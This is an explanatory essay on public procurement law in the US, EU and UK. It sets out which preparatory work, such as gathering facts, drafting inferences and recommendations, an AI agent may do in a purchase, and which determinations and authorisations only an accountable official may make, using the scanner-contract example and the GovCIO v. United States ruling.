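# What an AI agent may prepare, and what only an accountable person may decide, in a procurement

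## What is decided when an organisation buys something, and who decides it?

Procurement is how an organisation obtains goods, services or building work from outside suppliers. A public body spends public money, so procurement law regulates how it invites bids, compares them and records its reasons. A losing bidder can challenge the outcome through a formal procedure, called a bid protest in the US. Before anyone signs, any sizeable purchase produces a thick file of market surveys, specifications, price analyses, evaluation reports, chronologies and legal justifications. Staff with no power to sign have long written much of that file. Language-model software can now draft a good part of it, but the decisions in it belong to particular officials.

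US federal rules name those officials more precisely than European rules do, so a US purchase is easier to follow. The rules are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which most federal agencies use.

### From need to payment

Suppose a government hospital's contract for maintaining its scanners runs out in a year. The radiology department writes down what it needs, a contract specialist on the purchasing staff surveys the market, and together they draft a statement of work, the description of the service that bidders will price. In *AI in Contracting*, Jewell (2026), an Army contracting official, complains of weeks spent on market research and months on the statement of work. At this stage, the hospital's managers and budget officials decide whether it needs the service and can pay for it.

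The choice of procedure comes next and falls mainly to the contracting officer, the US official with written authority to sign and administer contracts for the government. The hospital could place an order under an existing government-wide contract, run its own competition, or make a direct award, which is a contract without competition and is lawful only when a listed exception applies. Staff prepare the market evidence, the acquisition plan and, for a direct award, a draft justification. The hospital must also choose a type of contract. According to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of Congress, a fixed price suits a need that the buyer can define well, while a vaguer need may call for reimbursing the supplier's costs.

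If the hospital runs a competition, it issues a solicitation, the document that invites bids and explains how officials will judge them. Much of the drafting is routine, but someone must decide how to weight the factors used to judge the bids. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 15.3* (2026) requires the solicitation to list every factor that will affect the award, with its relative importance. The solicitation must also normally state whether the non-price factors together count for significantly more than price, about the same, or significantly less. Officials have broad discretion over the factors, though they must always consider quality and nearly always price. A hospital that ranks response time far above price has partly decided which supplier will win before any bid arrives. The source selection authority, the official who will later choose the winner, therefore approves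 the selection strategy or acquisition plan before the solicitation goes out.

Bids then go to an evaluation board, which the source selection authority assembles from people with contracting, legal, technical and other expertise. Its members judge each bid solely on the published factors and document strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks. They may rate bids with colours, adjectives, numbers or rankings. The board reports on the bids but does not choose between them, and other officials make decisions while it works. The contracting officer decides which bids enter the "competitive range", the shortlist for negotiation with the government. The source selection authority decides whether a bidder's past contracts are similar enough to the new one to be relevant. Under the 2022 Defense Department procedures that Edwards (2025) quotes in *The Revolutionary Overhaul of FAR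 Part 15*, the board writes the notice that tells a bidder about its weaknesses, the contracting officer and a lawyer review it, and the contracting officer passes it to the bidder.

The source selection authority makes the selection. This is the contracting officer unless the head of the agency appoints someone else, and agencies assign the role differently. At the Commerce Department, under *Subpart 1315.3* of its rules, the contracting officer selects in competitions worth less than $10 million. In competitions worth $10 million or more, the head of the operating unit selects or delegates the decision to a sufficiently senior manager. At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, under *Subpart 2015.3*, the contracting officer selects after reviewing a panel's recommendation.

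Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the source selection authority (SSA) may use other people's reports and analyses, but the decision "shall represent the SSA's independent judgment". The file must give the reasons for any trade-off, such as paying more for faster repairs, but need not quantify it. A protest by Peraton, which had bid for an information technology order at the Social Security Administration, raised the question of how much of the work others may do. GAO, which hears bid protests, found that a contract specialist had done most of the work on the award summary. It still accepted the decision as the contracting officer's own because the specialist had worked under that officer's direction and supervision (PubKGroup, *CO Delegated Much of the Source Selection Work*).

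The contracting officer's award, rather than the choice of a winner, binds the government. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), contracting officers can bind the government only to the extent of the authority their superiors have delegated to them. They receive clear written instructions on the limits of that authority, and the public must have ready access to information about those limits. Before signing, the contracting officer must make sure that the purchase meets every legal requirement and has every clearance and approval. A specialist can collect and check off the clearances, but the officer remains responsible for ensuring that none is missing.

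Someone other than the person who signed the contract normally releases the money. The supplier services the scanners, a hospital employee inspects the work and reports on it, and the supplier sends its invoices. A finance official, the certifying officer, then approves each payment and can be personally liable for an improper one.

### Rules in the middle of a rewrite

Most agencies no longer work from the codified FAR. An executive order of April 2025 told officials to cut it back to provisions that statute requires or that serve a short list of purposes, and virtually all federal agencies have since adopted interim texts, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). Staff at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, have followed the interim text on negotiated contracts since 3 November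 2025, as Koses (2025) instructed in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three batches of proposed permanent rules in June 2026, and by 18 September the rule-writers had opened eight of the 12 planned rulemakings. In November, a senior budget official said the overhaul was "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026).

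The new text still has sections headed "Source selection responsibilities" and "Source selection decision", as the side-by-side contents in Edwards show, but it lets officials decide more for themselves. George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) describes a move from "shall" towards "may" and "should", with open encouragement of contracting officers' discretion. For example, under the codified text the shortlist consists of all the most highly rated bids, unless the officer trims it for efficiency. In the interim text that Koses summarises, it consists of the bids that the contracting officer "determines are best suited for further negotiation", a judgment that this wording does not tie to the ratings.

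### The same roles in Europe and in companies

Neither the European Union nor the UK has an exact equivalent of the US contracting officer. EU procurement law places its duties on the "contracting authority", meaning the public body as a whole, while national law and the body's own rules determine which official acts for it. The closest match to the US roles is in the EU institutions' own purchasing under the EU's Financial Regulation. There, an evaluation committee assesses the bids, an authorising officer awards the contract and commits the money, and an accounting officer makes the payment. The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, also places its duties on the contracting authority. In practice, a panel scores the bids and an official with delegated authority approves the award. The UK uses the title "accounting officer" differently. In a government department, it normally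 belongs to the most senior civil servant, who answers to Parliament for the department's spending.

A private company has far more freedom. Its board authorises staff to spend up to set limits. A site manager might approve orders up to one sum, the finance director up to a larger one, and the board anything above that. The company sets these limits itself and can change them, and a supplier that loses usually has no right to challenge the company's choice.

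### What an AI agent is

Three kinds of software are already used in purchasing, or soon will be. Fixed-rule software follows steps that a programmer set in advance. It can count pages, confirm that a bid includes the required attachments, or copy data from one system to another. Jewell gives the example of the Army's DORA bot (Determination of Responsibility Assistant), which helps check whether a bidder is fit to perform the contract. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word. It answers what a person types, and the person decides whether and how to use the answer.

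An AI agent is software built on a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, databases or email. If told to assemble the file for the scanner contract, it might look up the current contract, find that an amendment is missing, email the radiology department for it, search for other suppliers and draft a chronology. The software chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so nobody sets the sequence in advance. What it can do depends on which systems it can access, and with a login to the ordering system it could also place an order.

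The word "agent" is misleading here because in law an agent is a person with authority to act for another and bind them by those acts. A contracting officer is an agent of the government in roughly this sense. An AI agent is not a legal agent, and being able to send an order does not give it the authority to place one.

There is less published evidence of what public buyers do with AI in 2026 than commentary on what they could do. GAO notes that US agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, but that figure covers all their work, not just purchasing. Jewell describes fixed-process bots as "in high use". In one small example, the GSA memo by Koses advises purchasing staff with questions about the new rules to upload the text to GSAi, the agency's chatbot, and to email the policy office only if they still need help.

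The rest is mostly proposals. Jewell suggests that language models draft statements of work and justifications for limiting competition. The drafts would be 70 to 90 per cent finished, and a professional would then question and complete them. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists checking for missing items, sorting bids by evaluation factor, and writing summaries. The two works differ on how far to go at first. Jewell lists help with "down selects" (narrowing the field of bidders) alongside summarising. The George Mason article would have agencies start with administrative tasks and leave any influence on the comparison of bids, which it treats as the most sensitive stage, until last. Both works discuss tools that assist with tasks people give them, not AI agents as such.

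### Five kinds of output

Both works leave the decision to the official. Keeping it there requires carefully identifying what each piece of text in the file is, because a single memo can contain several quite different things.

| Output | What it is | Example from the scanner purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Sourced fact | A statement that a reader can check against a named document | The signed contract gives 30 September as its end date |
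| Inference | A conclusion from facts, which can be wrong even when the facts are right | Past competitions took ten months, so a new one will probably finish late |
| Recommendation | A proposal about what an official should do | Give the present supplier a six-month contract without competition |
| Determination | A formal conclusion by an authorised official that a legal condition is met or that an action may go ahead | The contracting officer concludes in writing that an exception to competition applies |
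| Authorisation | The act that commits the buyer | The contracting officer signs the six-month contract |

Procurement officials use the word "finding" for a sourced fact on which a decision rests, and the phrase "determinations and findings" is used throughout US practice. An AI agent can produce text of the first three kinds, and can also draft the wording of a determination or a contract. A draft determination may match the final one word for word, but the final one is a conclusion that an official with the necessary authority has reached and signed.

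Inferences cause more trouble than the table suggests because they are easily mistaken for facts. "No other company can service these scanners" usually means that somebody searched for other companies and found none, so its reliability depends on where and how thoroughly they searched. If the hospital wants to skip competition, its legal case may depend entirely on that claim.

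## What does it take to declare that a legal condition is met?

Suppose the company that maintains the hospital's scanners becomes insolvent and gives a week's notice that it will stop work. The hospital wants to sign with a replacement at once, but US federal law requires competition by default. The Congressional Research Service lists seven exceptions, including a single capable supplier, national security, and "unusual and compelling urgency". Agencies have some discretion over using these exceptions and must justify their choice in writing. The scanner emergency looks like a case of urgency, but an authorised official must first conclude that the circumstances meet the legal test.

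The test depends partly on facts staff can look up, such as dates and costs, and partly on judgment about words such as "compelling". US, EU and UK law all have an urgency exception, but the wording of the exception differs enough to change the result.

### The urgency exception in three legal systems

Under 41 USC 3304(a)(2), as officially published on GovInfo, a US civilian agency may limit the number of suppliers it approaches when its need is so unusually and compellingly urgent that the government "would be seriously injured" without that limit. A parallel statute covers the armed services.

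Part 6 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation implements the statute. Under the interim version, Part 6 of the *FAR Overhaul*, financial harm counts as injury. Neither poor planning by the office that needs the purchase nor concerns about the amount of money available can justify skipping competition. The contracting officer must still approach as many suppliers as is practicable. The contract may last only as long as the urgent work and a new competition require. It may not exceed a year, including all options (the buyer's rights to extend it), unless the head of the agency determines that exceptional circumstances apply.

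The codified rule, *6.302-2 Unusual and compelling urgency*, lists two conditions separately. The urgency must preclude full competition, and delay must threaten serious injury. The interim text joins them in one sentence, but the statute behind both versions still requires both conditions. The permanent replacement is a proposal, identified in a Federal Register notice (2026) as part of FAR Case 2026-002. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), it would give each exception its own sections on limitations and on justification.

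The EU rule is Article 32(2)(c) of Directive 2014/24, which member states have written into their national law. The UK rule is in Schedule 5 to the Procurement Act 2023.

| Element | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of urgency | Unusual and compelling | Extreme | Extreme and unavoidable |
| Cause | Not a lack of planning by the office that needs the purchase | Events that the buyer could not foresee, in circumstances not attributable to the buyer | The buyer could not foresee the urgency, and no act or omission of the buyer caused it |
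| Effect | Serious injury to the government unless it limits the number of suppliers | The buyer cannot meet the time limits of the ordinary procedures | The buyer cannot award the contract through a competition |
| Extent | As long as the need and a new competition require, normally a year at most | Only so far as strictly necessary | Only goods, services or works that are strictly necessary |
| Written reasons | A justification, which the agency publishes within 30 days after award | A report on the procedure, giving the circumstances | A transparency notice before award |

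The US test centres on harm and does not separately require the emergency to have been unforeseeable. If the scanner company's accounts had shown heavy losses for two years, a US contracting officer could still argue that idle scanners would seriously injure the government, although a protester would blame poor planning. An EU or UK official would have to explain why the hospital could not have foreseen the insolvency, so the same facts could fail the EU and UK tests.

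The EU's Court of Justice interprets the exception narrowly. The buyer must prove that it applies, including that the unforeseeable event caused the urgency. The exception is also harder to justify because the directive allows faster forms of competition. An urgent open procedure has a minimum of 15 days for bids instead of the usual 35, so a hospital that can keep its scanners running for a few months will struggle to show that it has no time to hold a competition.

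### A document that separates facts from conclusion

US agencies declare that a legal condition is met in a standard document called a "determination and findings". Part 1 of the *FAR Overhaul* defines it as a special form of written approval by an authorised official that a statute or regulation requires before certain contract actions. The findings are the facts or reasons that support the determination, and they must cover each requirement of the statute or regulation. The document also describes the proposed action, cites the law that permits it, and carries the official's signature and the date.

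For example, an agency may exclude a supplier from a competition to keep an alternative source in business, if the agency head determines that this would maintain competition and probably lower overall costs. The findings must include the estimated saving and explain how staff derived it. Technical staff and the requesting office supply the data, and the agency head or a delegate signs the determination. Without the estimate, the determination has no support on cost, even if the evidence on competition is good.

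The codified *Subpart 1.7* has almost the same definition, but it also requires enough facts to "clearly and convincingly justify" the determination. The interim text omits that phrase, so officials who use it no longer have an explicit standard for how strong the findings must be. The findings must still support every element of the test.

Urgency itself normally requires a different document, a justification and approval, which serves much the same purpose. It identifies the statutory exception, shows why the circumstances require it, and describes the market research or explains why there was none. For an urgent purchase, it must also use data, an estimated cost or some other rationale to show what harm the government would suffer. Technical staff certify that the data they provide are accurate and complete. The contracting officer then certifies the whole justification "to the best of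 the contracting officer's knowledge and belief". In an emergency, officials may write the justification after the award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay.

### Four layers in a declaration of urgency

Both documents separate the supporting material from the conclusion. A finer division helps in deciding what an AI agent can contribute. A declaration of urgency has four layers: the primary facts, the inferences from those facts, the application of the legal standard, and the discretionary decision whether to use the exception.

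The primary facts come from the documents. The scanner company's letter gives 10 March as the company's last day. The hospital has four scanners, and two other companies have written that they could start within a week. An AI agent can find such facts, attach the documents and put everything in date order. Under the US rules a person must still certify the data, so a member of staff signs a certificate that draws on the agent's list.

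Inferences go beyond what the documents state. For example, the service history may suggest that one scanner will fail within six weeks. An agent can also supply inferences if it states the basis and uncertainty of each, so that an engineer or a contract specialist can dispute it. A single estimate may matter a great deal. If the hospital could order the same service in three weeks under an existing government-wide contract, most of the urgency would disappear.

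Applying the legal standard means judging whether the likely breakdown amounts to serious injury, whether the urgency is compelling, and whether the hospital should have planned for it. An agent can match the facts to each element of the test, look up earlier rulings and draft arguments for and against. This work is legal argument, and the official must still decide whether the standard is met.

Even when the facts clearly meet the test, the official still has a choice, because the US, EU and UK rules all permit a direct award but don't require one. The official could run a quick competition between the two companies that replied, sign for three months instead of a year, or send patients to another hospital while a full competition runs. Each option trades patients' waiting time against price and fairness to other suppliers. An agent can list these options, estimate their drawbacks and recommend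 one. The official has to decide which drawbacks the hospital should accept, and answer for that decision.

### The tax agency's scanning contract

The U.S. Court of Federal Claims' ruling in *Govcio, LLC v. United States* (2025) shows what happens when a file has facts, a conclusion and all the right signatures but lacks a step between the facts and the conclusion. The case, which did not involve AI, concerned a contract that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, awarded without competition to Iron Mountain, a company that scans and stores documents.

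The IRS had been planning since 2021 to digitise the paper it receives. On 25 March 2025 an executive order required the Treasury, its parent department, to stop issuing paper cheques by 30 September and to move payments to digital form, with narrow exceptions. On 4 April the IRS asked companies what scanning services they could provide for incoming tax forms, and gave them four days to answer. Three days after the deadline, an IRS employee wrote in an email that the agency would keep its existing supplier, Iron Mountain, under a "bridge contract", a short contract that maintains a service until a longer one is ready. The IRS justified this in its acquisition plan of 16 April on the grounds that only Iron Mountain could do the work. Iron Mountain received the contract, worth up to $142.4 million, on 29 April.

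GovCIO, a competitor, protested, and 22nd Century Technologies later did the same. On 19 May the IRS shortened the contract's initial period and issued its formal justification. Officials had earlier claimed that Iron Mountain was the only capable supplier, but they now relied on a different exception, claiming an "urgent and compelling need" and unacceptable delays under ordinary procedures. This exception comes from the rules for ordering under contracts that GSA has already negotiated, but it closely resembles the one in Part 6. GSA has since proposed moving those ordering rules into its own regulation, as Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

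The contracting officer, the advocate for competition and other IRS officials had certified the justification, and a senior Treasury official had approved it. The protesters accepted that it met the procedural requirements. The remaining dispute was over whether the claim of urgency had a rational basis in the administrative record, the material the officials had when they decided.

The court concluded that it did not. The executive order concerned payments to and from the Treasury, while the contract was for scanning tax forms and letters, and nothing in the justification connected the two. The need was not new either. The IRS had been working under a 2019 digitisation mandate, had run pilot projects and had announced a paperless programme in 2023. If the order had suddenly made the work urgent, the justification had to explain how, but it referred only in general terms to mandates and government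 priorities.

At the hearing, Iron Mountain's counsel supplied the missing step by arguing that the IRS had understood the order to require digitisation more broadly, including of incoming paper. The court found the argument persuasive and accepted that, if true, it would close the gap. But the court wrote that an "agency must explain its own decision", and it refused to rely on the argument because it came from lawyers and appeared nowhere in the record.

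The court sent the justification back to the IRS for 30 days and let Iron Mountain continue in the meantime, because the IRS could probably fix the fault and an interruption would be expensive. In the justification, the IRS had estimated that delay would cost at least $173,000 a day. The IRS could either explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision. If it compared suppliers, it had to put specific evidence in the record, and the necessary officials had to approve the purchase based on the revised justification.

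The court objected to the lack of an explanation. It expressly declined to hold that no urgency existed, and thought that it probably did. *Executive Orders Don't Trump the FAR*, a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, reports a stronger result, that the government "could not credibly claim" the order had suddenly created urgency. An official or AI agent that relied on the summary alone would learn the wrong rule.

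In terms of the four layers, the IRS had ample primary facts and some useful inferences about backlogs and costs, but there was a gap between these and the legal conclusion. To conclude that an order about payments created an urgent need for scanning, officials had to interpret the order and explain how it had changed their timetable. An AI agent could have pointed out the mismatch between the order and the contract before anyone signed. It could also have drafted the missing explanation, and the lawyers' success at the hearing suggests that a persuasive one was not hard to write.

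But the missing explanation was a claim about how IRS officials had understood the order and why they had acted on it. If an agent drafts such a claim and the officials consider it, agree with it and adopt it before they decide, it becomes their reasoning, just as a paragraph drafted by a contract specialist would. If they sign without considering it, the record contains a good explanation that nobody at the agency relied on, and a court that reviews only the record might never discover this.

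### Where fact and law run together

The four layers depend on someone being able to tell a fact from a legal judgment, but many of the words in these tests, such as "unforeseeable", combine the two. In *Commission v Germany*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in 1996, a German waterways office had awarded a contract for dredging the river Ems without a competitive call. It blamed the urgency on a regional authority's refusal to approve the original plan. The court held that a body with the power to approve a plan may also object to it, so the refusal was foreseeable. More research into the refusal would not have settled whether it was foreseeable, because that depended on what a public buyer ought to expect.

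"Strictly necessary" raises the same difficulty. The number of scans the hospital can postpone depends partly on medical facts and partly on how long a patient should have to wait. Anyone gathering evidence on the question needs some idea of the answer before starting. The US definition of findings likewise includes "reasons" as well as facts. In the IRS file, a market research summary stated that there was an urgent and compelling need. That was the legal conclusion, but in a research document readers could easily mistake it for something the researchers had discovered.

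A division between fact and legal judgment can be useful without being exact, because a drafter can usually separate the two in a mixed statement. "The insolvency was unforeseeable" might become three checkable statements: the company filed accounts showing a loss in May, the hospital's files contain no sign that anyone read them, and the company never missed a service visit before March. The official then decides whether a careful buyer would have seen the insolvency coming. In the German case, the refusal and its date are likewise checkable facts, while what the waterways office should have expected is a matter of judgment. If a statement can't be divided this way, the drafter can treat all of it as legal judgment and leave it to the official.

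This answers the objection about wording better than the one about selection. The emergency looks sudden if the chronology begins with the scanner company's letter, but it looks like poor planning if the chronology begins two years earlier, with the first losses. Every entry in both versions could be accurate and correctly labelled as fact.

### Conditions that software can check

Other legal conditions require very little judgment. One example is whether a supplier has an active registration on a given day in the System for Award Management, the US government's supplier database. Fixed-rule software can look this up and record the result, so there is little reason to use a language model.

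Value thresholds work similarly. Under the interim Part 6, the contracting officer's own certification is enough for a direct award of up to $900,000. The agency's advocate for competition must approve awards above that, up to $20 million. At most civilian agencies, the head of the procuring activity approves awards up to $90 million, and the senior procurement executive approves larger ones. Software can identify the right approver from the value and the agency, as long as someone keeps the figures current. According to Wiley, the proposed permanent rule would raise the contracting officer's limit to $10 million at the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, and leave it at $900,000 elsewhere.

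The value used in such a check may itself be a judgment. Under the interim Part 1, it is the final value the agency anticipates, including all options. For the scanner contract, someone must therefore estimate how many repairs the hospital will need. The contracting officer can give the approval if the estimate is $880,000 but not if it is $920,000, so whoever makes the estimate also determines who must approve.

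A mechanical check can also raise a question that only an official may answer. After the protest, the IRS divided its scanning contract into three months and nine one-month options, with a possible extension. The court noted that if the IRS used every option, Iron Mountain could continue until 24 October 2026, about 18 months after it had started. If Part 6 had governed the order, software could have counted the months and flagged the one-year limit. The head of the agency would then have had to determine whether the circumstances were exceptional enough to justify exceeding it.

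## What may people without authority already do for the official who decides?

Public buyers relied on outsiders long before they had language models. The hospital could hire a consulting firm to survey the market for scanner maintenance, draft the statement of work, estimate a fair price and advise on whether the urgency exception applies, but nobody at the firm could sign the contract. The US rules for such firms detail what people without authority may do for an official who has it, so they are an obvious starting point for deciding what an AI agent may do.

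### Two lists for contractors

Under US rules, work is an "inherently governmental function" if it is so closely tied to the public interest that only government employees may perform it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) gives 20 examples, including commanding troops and awarding contracts, and forbids agencies to contract them out. A second list gives 19 examples of work that contractors may generally do. Neither list is exhaustive. The entries that matter most for a purchase pair up as follows.

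| Subject | Contractors may not | Contractors may |
|---|---|---|
| The need | Determine what the government will acquire | Support acquisition planning |
| Contract documents | Approve them, including requirements and evaluation criteria | Help develop statements of work |
| Bids | Vote on a source selection board | Evaluate bids technically, advise a source selection board, or vote on a source evaluation board |
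| Costs | Determine whether contract costs are reasonable, allocable and allowable | Estimate what something should cost, and examine routine invoices |
| Law | Determine agency policy, such as the content and application of regulations | Give officials legal advice and interpret regulations for them |
| Commitment | Award or terminate a contract | (no matching entry) |
| Performance | Accept or reject a supplier's work | Inspect it |

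In most rows, the contractor supplies material and a government employee decides what to do with it. The contractor may do the most in the row on law, where it may tell the hospital's contracting officer what "compelling" means and argue that the insolvency meets the test, but may not make the determination.

According to the row on bids, contractors may vote on one board but not on the selection board, probably because only the selection board helps to choose the winner.

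A few entries don't follow the pattern. An agency may let a contractor buy supplies on its behalf within set price ranges and under other reasonable conditions, so contractors can make some limited purchasing choices. The regulation also lets only employees draft testimony to Congress, replies to congressional letters, and an agency's responses to audit reports from GAO or an inspector general. A consultant could therefore draft the hospital's justification for a direct award, but not its response to a GAO audit report that criticised the award. The regulation doesn't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that officials use these documents to account for their own conduct, and an account written by someone else is less useful to the people overseeing them.

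### Work close to the line

The permitted list includes a warning that some of its services may approach being inherently governmental because of their nature, how the contractor performs them, or how the agency supervises the contractor. Officials describe such work as "closely associated" with inherently governmental functions. For example, a consultant might give the contracting officer three ways to keep the scanners running, with the evidence for each. Another might give a single finished recommendation to an officer who lacks the time or knowledge to question it. Both consultants are supporting acquisition planning, but the second comes much closer to making the decision.

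Agencies must therefore take precautions before and during a contract. Before the solicitation goes out, the agency head or a designated official must give the contracting officer a written determination that none of the work is inherently governmental. The assessment should emphasise how far the circumstances restrict the discretion, decision-making responsibility or accountability of the officials who will use the contractor's work. It therefore covers the choices those officials will still have when they receive the work, as well as the contractor's formal tasks.

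Part 37 of the *FAR Overhaul* requires special oversight of contractors whose recommendations, analyses or reports can influence government decisions. Agencies must assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors performing reserved functions. Contractor staff must identify themselves as contractors in meetings and on government telephones if their status might be unclear, unless the agency sees no risk of confusion or harm. Their documents must be clearly marked as contractor work or disclose their involvement.

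Although the permitted list includes technical evaluation, an agency may normally pay outside advisers to analyse any aspect of bids for a new contract only if its head has determined that suitably trained government personnel are not readily available at that agency or another federal agency. Officials must make that determination before the adviser sees any bid and, if practicable, before the solicitation. Federally funded research centres and advisers authorised by another law are exempt.

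The regulation limits personal conflicts of interest among contractor employees who perform procurement tasks closely associated with inherently governmental functions. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Extension of Limitations on Contractor Employee Personal Conflicts of Interest*, a proposed rule under a 2013 defence statute, would apply the limits to all closely associated functions, in procurement or elsewhere.

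### What the rewrite changes

The rewrite of the federal rules largely preserves both lists. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7*, told GSA staff that the interim text retains the provisions on inherently governmental functions, mainly with plain-language edits and some reorganisation, and also retains White House policy letter 11-01 on such functions. Part 7 of the *FAR Overhaul* still reserves all the procurement decisions in the table for employees. The permitted list now groups twelve entries, including legal advice and membership of evaluation boards, under "contract management support".

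Two changes of wording in the interim text could matter in a dispute. It describes contractors giving "assistance in" technical evaluation of bids rather than "providing technical evaluation", and a lawyer might read that as a smaller role. It also warns that permitted work may "cross the line", instead of the codified text's warning that such work may "approach" the reserved category.

The proposed permanent rules would move the subject to Part 37, which covers service contracts. The FAR Council, which writes these rules, explains in its proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), that planners need to know which work contractors can legally perform before they plan a service contract. The council says its revisions to Part 37 do not substantively change policy. The public had until 23 July 2026 to comment, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

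### Advice from outsiders, decisions by the agency

US courts have also considered how far an agency may rely on outsiders when no contract is involved. The leading case is *US Telecom Association v. FCC*, which the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit decided in 2004. Under a 1996 statute, established telephone companies had to lease parts of their networks to competitors that would be "impaired" without them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide when competitors would be impaired. For some parts of the network, it passed that decision to state utility commissions, which knew their local markets better.

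The court struck this down. It presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise. To delegate to outsiders, even public bodies like these, the agency must show that Congress authorised it. The court's two main reasons were that handing a decision to outsiders blurs the lines of accountability and that outsiders may not share the agency's aims and perspective.

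Agencies may still get facts or advice from outsiders, or make an approval depend on another body's decision if that decision is reasonably connected to the approval. But an agency that asks for advice must make the final decision itself. The court warned that "rubber-stamping" someone else's decision does not count as taking advice, and that a vague claim to final authority does not make the arrangement lawful.

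In the scanner example, the ruling would let the hospital ask a consultant which companies could start within a week and whether the situation meets the urgency test. The hospital could not agree in advance to make a direct award whenever the consultant concluded that the situation met the test. The case concerned regulation, not purchasing, but a contracting officer's power also comes from statute through a chain of delegation, and the concern about accountability is the same.

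The court distinguished between subordinates and outsiders, and software is neither. An agency arguing that its AI agent is more like a subordinate would have to explain why the favourable presumption should cover something no superior can hold to account.

### Officials who decide in a minister's name

When the British Parliament gives a power to a minister, a civil servant in the minister's department can normally make the decision, not just prepare it, without any written delegation. Lawyers call this the Carltona principle, after a 1943 Court of Appeal case. The government had requisitioned a food company's factory, and the company objected that an official had made the decision instead of the people named in the regulations. The court held that the official's decision was, constitutionally, the minister's own.

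Lord Greene, who gave the judgment, reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform them all personally. He also reasoned that they answer to Parliament for what their officials do, and would have to answer for giving an important decision to someone too junior. The principle covers ministers' departments, but bodies such as local councils need other powers to delegate. It also differs from the US system, in which contracting officers hold individual written authority.

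Whether the principle extends to software is disputed. Supporters can argue that computers help with the same problem of volume, and that the minister can answer to Parliament for a system as well as for a person. Opponents can reply that a computer program holds no office, and that Lord Greene had in mind responsible officials whom a minister selects for their experience and who can explain themselves and face discipline.

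Parliament has sometimes avoided the dispute by legislating. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Parliament may have included this provision because the Carltona principle did not cover computers, or only to remove doubt about whether it did.

The dispute is about software that decides, so an AI agent can prepare a file whichever side is right. A limit on the principle matters more for preparation. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal refused to treat the minister as knowing everything that civil servants knew. An official may decide for the minister, but a minister who decides personally needs an adequate briefing. By the same reasoning, the official has not considered a fact that an AI agent found but left out of its summary.

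### From contractors to AI agents

Under these rules, contractors may prepare the evidence for a procurement decision. People who favour using AI agents for preparation can argue that an agent may do the same, because it is like a contractor, or like a tool, in the ways that matter.

The first premise is true, subject to the safeguards for work close to the line. But the contractor lists are not enough to settle the question, because they govern contracts, not software. The stated purpose of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) is to keep contractors from performing inherently governmental functions, and the subpart applies to "all contracts for services". If the hospital hires a firm to evaluate bids and the firm uses an AI agent, the lists cover that contract. They do not directly apply if a hospital employee uses an agent that the hospital runs itself.

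A subscription to an AI agent that delivers finished bid analyses is harder to classify. The interim rules define a service contract as one that directly engages a contractor's "time and effort" to perform a task, which fits a consultant better than a software licence. They also exclude most routine information technology services from the kind of advice that triggers the restriction on outside evaluation. A vendor could rely on both points, but for the second it would have to persuade a court that analysing bids is a routine information technology service.

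The second premise is weaker. A contractor that invents a market survey can lose its contract, be sued and be barred from government work. Lawyers can question its employees about which companies they called, and an employee with shares in a bidder can be taken off the job. An AI agent has no money or career to lose and cannot testify. Its maker may be liable under the terms of sale, and may have a conflict of interest, for instance if it is also bidding for the contract.

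These differences matter little for facts that are easy to check. A reader can verify the end date of the scanner contract the same way whether a consultant or an agent found it. The differences matter more for a claim such as "no other company can service these scanners", because few readers will repeat the whole search. The threat of sanctions gives some assurance that a consultant really looked, but for an AI agent that assurance has to come from a record of the search and from someone who tests it.

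The usual reply is that an AI agent is a tool, and the official who uses it remains the actor. On this view, a hospital that uses a spreadsheet for price analysis has not delegated the analysis or legal responsibility for it to the spreadsheet. George Mason University's article on AI in source selection similarly notes that agencies already use pricing tools, analytics platforms and evaluation contractors, and treats who has the authority to decide as the more important issue. It says the question of whether AI-assisted evaluation is inherently governmental is unlikely to have an absolute answer.

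This reply works for responsibility, because the official who signs can't blame the software any more than a spreadsheet. It works less well for knowledge. A person who builds a spreadsheet chooses the data and the formulas, while an AI agent chooses which databases to search and which documents to leave out. Its user may know as little about how it worked as a consultant's client would. An agency that treats the agent as a contractor to get permission to use it therefore can't treat it as a spreadsheet to avoid supervising it.

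Many of the contractor safeguards carry over easily to an AI agent because they place duties on the agency. The agency can label the agent's documents, assign qualified employees to oversee the work, and assess in writing how far the output restricts an official's choice. Safeguards that depend on the contractor's own conduct, such as disclosing personal interests, have no direct equivalent, so stricter checking has to replace them.

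*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), a paper about using AI to help govern AI, compares AI systems to the expert agencies that a legislature creates. Congress gives power to agencies that know more than it does and may pursue aims of their own. Courts often cannot judge whether an agency's technical conclusions are right, but they can check that it gave its true reasons and considered the whole record. A contracting officer with a long file from an AI agent has a similar problem, and could ask for reasons and sources without redoing all the work.

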